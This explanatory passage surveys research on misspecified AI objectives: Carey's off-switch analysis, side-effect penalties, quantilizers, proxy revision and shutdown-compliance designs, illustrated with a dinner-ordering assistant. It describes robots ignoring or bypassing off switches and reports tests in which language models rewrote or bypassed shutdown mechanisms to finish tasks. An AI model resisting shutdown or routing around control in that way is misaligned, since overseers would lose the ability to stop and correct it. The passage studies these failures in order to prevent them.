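Inverse reward design needs a set of candidate rewards. A follow-up, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), assumes only that the robot can start with a probability for each candidate and update it. Updating changes how likely each candidate is but cannot add a new one. Suppose a user complains about a cold meal from the canteen, and every candidate the assistant considers depends only on price and speed. The assistant will conclude that she dislikes waiting. More complaints will make it more certain of this, and it will see less reason to ask her.

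*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how much harm this kind of misplaced certainty can do. In *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL), a robot tries to maximise a person's reward but has to learn from that person what the reward is. Earlier work had shown that such a robot has a reason to obey an order to shut down, because the order is evidence that carrying on would be bad. Carey examined what happens if the robot's model of the reward contains a mistake.

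In his game, the robot can choose a safe option worth 1 point or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Only the person knows θ, and she advises the robot. In one case in ten, a programming error changes the minus sign to a plus. The faulty robot believes the risky option is worth 2 or 54, so it takes that option regardless of her advice. If θ is 1, she loses 50 points. This happens 5% of the time, so even if the robot chooses correctly in every other case, the average result is 0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.05.

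Carey then tried several ways of adding an off switch that the person can use after the robot has started on the risky option.

| Design | What the faulty robot does |
|---|---|
| The robot decides whether to obey the switch | Ignores it, because it expects to gain by continuing |
| The programmers hard-code obedience | Stops when told, so the average result can reach 0.9 |
| Hard-coded obedience, but another route bypasses the switch | Takes the other route |
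| A large reward for shutting down | Stops, but so does a working robot, and neither achieves anything |
| A reward for stopping equal to what it expected from continuing | Stops if bypassing the switch has a cost, but bypasses it for even a tiny gain |

Carey notes that a wrong prior (the prior is the robot's initial set of probabilities) can cause the same trouble as a wrong sign. A set of candidate objectives that omits temperature is a wrong prior, because it gives the right objective a probability of zero. Carey argues that to avoid the problem entirely, a system would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and no computer can reason over all possible values and worlds. He would rather have shutdown depend on one small module that engineers can verify.

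### Replies to Carey's objection

One possible reply is to have the robot test its own assumptions. In 2017, Milli and colleagues proposed policy-mixing, in which the robot follows a person's orders for a set number of steps, then checks how accurately its model predicts those orders. This resembles the low-β test for missing features in people's choices. Carey answers that a system that handles only some kinds of mistake will still fail to accept correction when it makes other kinds.

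*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) derives exactly how far a person's behaviour can depart from each of the standard models of choice before a system draws false conclusions about the person's reward. These results concern errors in the model of how a person chooses, so they do not help a designer whose list of factors is incomplete.

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) identify a mistake that ordinary training data can introduce. In their model, a robot learns from a person's preferences, then proposes a new action. It can carry out the action, do nothing, or defer to the person, who either allows the action or switches the robot off. They prove that if the person sometimes errs and the robot is certain about what she wants, deferring is never its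 best choice.

For example, suppose the dinner assistant is sure that a new dish is one point better than the usual one, and the user recognises the better dish 90% of the time. Ordering the new dish gains 1 point, while asking her gains only 0.9 on average. Suppose instead that the assistant thinks the new dish is equally likely to be three points better or two points worse. Ordering it then gains 0.5 points on average, while asking gains 0.5 × 0.9 × 3 − 0.5 × 0.1 × 2 = 1.25. Uncertainty gives the assistant a reason to ask, but that reason isn't always sufficient. If she recognised the better dish only 55% of the time, asking would gain 0.375 on average, less than the 0.5 from ordering without her.

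A person with incomplete preferences can look error-prone when she isn't. Suppose a user must choose between quick noodles and a hotter curry, and has no settled view on how speed and warmth compare. If the app forces her to pick, she may choose noodles today and curry tomorrow. An assistant that represents her wishes by a single utility function will treat the reversal as a mistake, and if it is also certain about that function, it will stop deferring to her. Benavoli and colleagues point out that the preference data used to train language models usually come from forced choices like this one.

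One proposed remedy is to let a person answer that two options are incomparable, and to have the system learn several utility functions for that person, such as one for speed and one for warmth. Deferring to a rational person is then provably never worse than the alternatives, even when the system is certain. In effect, the system now considers that a person's preferences may violate the completeness axiom of decision theory.

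This only partly answers Carey. A system with several utility functions can represent more people, but if the data describing each meal leave out temperature, none of those functions can depend on it. Benavoli and colleagues have a better reply to his worry about computing power. They simulated 1,000 cases in which a robot learned from 30 noisy preferences. A robot that kept only its best estimate never deferred. Three ways of tracking uncertainty, from a quick approximation to a method that needs much more computation, led to similar decisions. However, the simulated people's utilities came from the same general family of functions that the robot's model used, so the simulations could not test what happens when a person's utility falls outside that family.

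### Penalties for side effects

Even if a system is uncertain about the factors in its objective, it has no reason to protect the factors left out. Designers can give it a reason by adding a side-effect penalty, which lowers the system's score for any change it makes to the world. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe an early proposal, made by Armstrong and Levinstein in 2017, to compare the likely states of the world with those that would be likely if the system had never existed, and to penalise large differences.

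Many differences are harmless, however, and a robot that moves a box has done less damage than one that breaks a vase. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability*, penalise actions that make other states harder to reach. Let *R*(*x*; *y*) measure how easily the system can get from state *x* to state *y*, from 1 if it is already there to 0 if it never can. If *s*ₜ is the current state and *s*′ₜ is a baseline state, such as the one that would exist if the system had done nothing, the penalty is

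*d*(*s*ₜ; *s*′ₜ) = (1/|*S*|) Σ max(*R*(*s*′ₜ; *s*) − *R*(*s*ₜ; *s*), 0),

where the sum runs over all the states *s* in the set *S*. The system maximises its reward minus β times this penalty.

Suppose a room has four possible states, because a vase is either whole or broken and a box is either by the door or by the window. For simplicity, let *R* be 1 for any state the robot can reach and 0 otherwise. From the baseline, with the vase whole, the robot can reach all four states. If it moves the box, it can still reach all four, so the penalty is 0. If it breaks the vase, it can no longer reach the two states with a whole vase, so the penalty is 2/4, or 0.5, even though nobody listed the vase as something that matters.

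In one experiment, a box blocked the robot's way to its goal. To take the shortest path, the robot had to push the box into a corner, where it could never get it out. On a longer path, it could push the box somewhere it could later move it back from. Without a penalty the robot took the shortest path, and with the relative reachability penalty it took the longer one.

The baseline, meaning the state the robot compares the world with, matters as much as the measure. In another test environment, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so a robot that uses the world's starting state as its baseline has an incentive to take the sushi off the belt. Comparing the world with what would have happened if the robot had never acted removes that incentive but can create another. A robot that earns a reward for rescuing a vase from the belt may put it back on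 the belt afterwards, because without the robot the vase would have broken. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment avoids both problems.

*Attainable utility preservation* measures changes in what the system could achieve. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2020), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, give the system a set of auxiliary rewards, which can be random, and subtract a penalty from its main reward *R*:

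*R*(*s*, *a*) − (λ / scale) Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|.

*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the highest total of auxiliary reward *i* that the system could expect to collect after taking action *a* in state *s*, and ∅ means doing nothing. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the scale keeps it independent of the units. Suppose a dinner assistant has two auxiliary goals, on which it could score 5 and 4. Spending the month's food budget on one subscription cuts these scores to 2 and 1, a total change of 6. Gaining access to the user's savings raises them to 9 and 8, a total change of 8. The formula penalises gains as well as losses, which discourages the assistant from acquiring power it does not need.

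*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested the method in SafeLife, a collection of games in which a careless agent can destroy patterns unrelated to its task. With only one randomly generated auxiliary reward, agents completed the tasks while avoiding many side effects.

Such penalties protect people's options rather than their welfare, and a cold dinner barely reduces anyone's options. The user can order from the noodle bar tomorrow, so an assistant with either penalty could still bring her the canteen's meal every evening. The penalties also apply to changes that people want. The system does nothing if the penalty's weight is too high, and the penalty has no effect if the weight is too low. To choose the weight, designers need some idea of how bad the unknown side effects are.

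### Clues in the existing world, and permission to change it

A robot entering a room can learn something from an unbroken vase in the middle of the floor. People have walked through that room many times, so if the vase is still whole, they have probably been avoiding it. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, turn this into an algorithm. It imagines the ways a person could have behaved before the robot arrived and asks which rewards make the observed state likely:

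P(θ | *s*₀) ∝ P(θ) Σ P(τ | θ),

where θ is a possible reward, *s*₀ is the state the robot finds, and the sum covers every past sequence of events τ that ends in *s*₀. In their simulated room, the robot's instructions mentioned only its destination. It worked out that breaking the vase was bad and walked around it.

The dinner assistant could use the restaurants saved in a user's account to estimate whether she cares if her food arrives hot. Suppose half the restaurants in the city deliver hot food and all five on her list do. If she doesn't care about temperature, the chance that all five would deliver hot food is 1 in 32, or about 3%. Suppose that chance is 90% if she does care. An assistant that began with even odds would now be about 97% sure that she cares.

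This inference works only if people's wishes have affected what the system finds. The researchers also tried a room where the vase stood far from anywhere the person would walk. It would have survived whether or not she cared about it, so the robot learned nothing. Similarly, if every restaurant near the user delivers hot food, the system can't tell from her list whether she cares about temperature. The algorithm also needs a model of how people's actions change the world, and a wrong model would lead it to false conclusions about the past.

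The system can also ask for permission. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality in Factored Markov Decision Processes*, describe the world by a list of features. The user has told the robot that it may change some features and must not change others. The robot treats the rest as forbidden until she gives permission, and it can ask about only a few. It chooses the questions that minimize its largest possible *regret*, which is the reward it loses by not knowing what she would have allowed.

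Suppose the assistant could gain 1.5 points by switching restaurants and 0.8 by moving dinner to a later hour, but it may ask about only one of these changes. It asks about the restaurant, because it can then lose at most 0.8 points by not knowing whether it may change the hour, whereas asking about the hour could leave it 1.5 points worse off. It never needs to ask about changes that would not help it. But the method can forbid only changes to features on the list, so if the list omits the food's temperature, the assistant may change that without asking.

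### Choosing from the best 10%

The catastrophes that Cross and colleagues describe depend on a system that searches without limit for the highest score. A *quantilizer*, which Taylor defined in *Quantilizers* (2016), searches less hard. It starts with a base distribution, which gives each action a probability, such as how often people take it. It then picks at random from the best-scoring fraction *q* of that distribution, according to those probabilities.

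Suppose the dinner assistant has 1,000 possible orders, all equally likely in the base distribution. With *q* at 10%, it ranks them by its objective, keeps the best 100 and picks one of those at random. Each of the 100 now has a probability of 1 in 100, ten times what it had before, and no order can gain more than that. For any harm *c* that is never negative, this gives

expected *c* under the quantilizer ≤ (1/*q*) × expected *c* under the base distribution.

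The bound holds even if nobody knows what the harm is. Suppose the highest-scoring order contains something that makes the user seriously ill. If the scores are evenly spaced from 0.01 to 10, the assistant's choice of *q* has these effects.

| Orders it chooses from | Average score | Chance of the harmful order |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 5.005 | 0.1% |
| Best 100 | 9.505 | 1% |
| Best 10 | 9.955 | 10% |
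| Best 1 | 10 | 100% |

The assistant loses about half a point by choosing at random from the best 100 orders, but the chance of harm falls from 100% to 1%. It loses more when one order is far better than all the others, because it will choose that order only once in 100 times.

Quantilizers protect poorly against common faults. If 300 of the 1,000 orders arrive cold, the bound on the chance of a cold dinner is 10 × 30%, or 300%, which rules nothing out. Cold meals also tend to be cheap, so the best 100 might all be cold. The method therefore suits omitted factors that cause rare but severe harm under the base distribution.

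The protection also weakens with repetition. If the assistant draws a new order every evening, with a 1% chance each time of drawing the harmful one, the chance of at least one harmful order in a year is about 97%. Picking at random from all 1,000 orders each evening would carry a risk of about 31%. Orders that real customers have placed are probably a safer base distribution than a list of everything the app can produce, because customers tend not to order what harms them. No such record exists for a task that nobody has done before.

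### Changing the objective as the world changes

All these designs leave the written objective unchanged. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies within their model of competing factors. The system can hold every omitted factor at its current value while it raises the listed ones, or people can revise the objective as the system works.

In the dinner example with four factors, holding temperature and variety at 6 means the assistant can use only resources that were previously unused. True utility rises from 16 to 19.5, after which the assistant cannot raise its objective. The restriction prevents the later fall to 14.1, but also the last improvement, to 20, which would require slightly cooler and less varied food.

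A system can still do harm between revisions of its objective. If it can waste resources, it might destroy a great deal of an omitted factor for a tiny gain in a listed one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that in this worst case, a person can do no better than switch the system off at once and gain nothing. They therefore assume a system that reduces omitted factors only to increase listed ones. Under that assumption, if people keep the objective focused on the factors that currently matter most at the margin, and the system moves slowly enough between revisions, true utility is certain to rise until those factors no longer matter more than the others.

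Combining both remedies brings the system to the best state. At each revision, the objective includes only two factors, the one true utility is most sensitive to and the one it is least sensitive to, and the system holds everything else fixed. The dinner assistant reaches the best state in two rounds after using up the slack.

| Round | Objective | Price | Speed | Temperature | Variety | True utility |
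|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 3.74 | 3.74 | 6 | 6 | 19.5 |
| 1 | Price + temperature | 5 | 3.74 | 5 | 6 | 19.7 |
| 2 | Speed + variety | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

To write these objectives, the designer has to measure temperature and variety, the two factors the original objective left out. This is Neth's main objection. A designer who could measure every factor might not need a proxy. Working out which factor matters most at the margin also requires measuring true utility, and the system cannot reliably hold a factor fixed if nobody can tell whether it has changed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell themselves expect that protecting a large and unknown set of attributes will remain difficult.

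Neth still accepts that changing the proxy can sometimes prevent failure, and proposes a rule called "chill optimization" that requires less knowledge. The designer builds the best proxy she can and lets the system optimise it. She only needs to know whether things are getting better or worse overall. If they get worse, she stops the system, tries to build a better proxy and starts again.

Suppose the designer asks the user for her overall opinion each time the four-factor objective rises by 2 points. When the objective reaches 10, true utility is 20. At 12, true utility has fallen to 19.5, and the designer stops if the user notices. If she doesn't notice the drop, the next check comes at 14, when true utility is back to 16. The rule also doesn't guarantee any improvement. The assistant's first order from the canteen already left the user worse off, and stopping after that meal would only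 have prevented more like it.

The user may not know that things are getting worse, as with the salt she can't taste. Delayed effects could also lead the designer to stop too late, or to blame a new objective for damage done by the old one. Neth thinks that recognising a failing proxy is generally hard, for people as well as AI systems.

Stopping also depends on the system letting people stop it. Benavoli and colleagues describe tests by Schlatter and colleagues in which language models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were given a series of tasks and warned that they would be shut down before finishing. Some models sometimes rewrote or bypassed the shutdown mechanism to finish the tasks. Most resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt rather than the user's message, although developers generally intend system prompts to take priority.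 Neth cites similar evidence but notes that some of this behaviour may be role-play. He still thinks it is easier to build systems that accept being switched off than to find the right proxy for every situation.

A system whose objective includes a bonus for obedience may still gain more by disobeying. If obeying a shutdown order is worth 100 points and each remaining task is worth 30, a system with four tasks left can earn 120 points by ignoring the order. Benavoli and colleagues propose a *lexicographic* objective, which compares options first by whether they comply with the person's shutdown instruction, and considers the tasks only when options tie on that. No number of finished tasks could then outweigh an order to stop. Unlike Carey's design, which gives a large reward for stopping, this objective gives the system no reason to shut itself down when nobody has asked it to. The priority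 would be hard to learn from examples of people's preferences, so Benavoli and colleagues suggest building it in, but they leave how to do so to future work.
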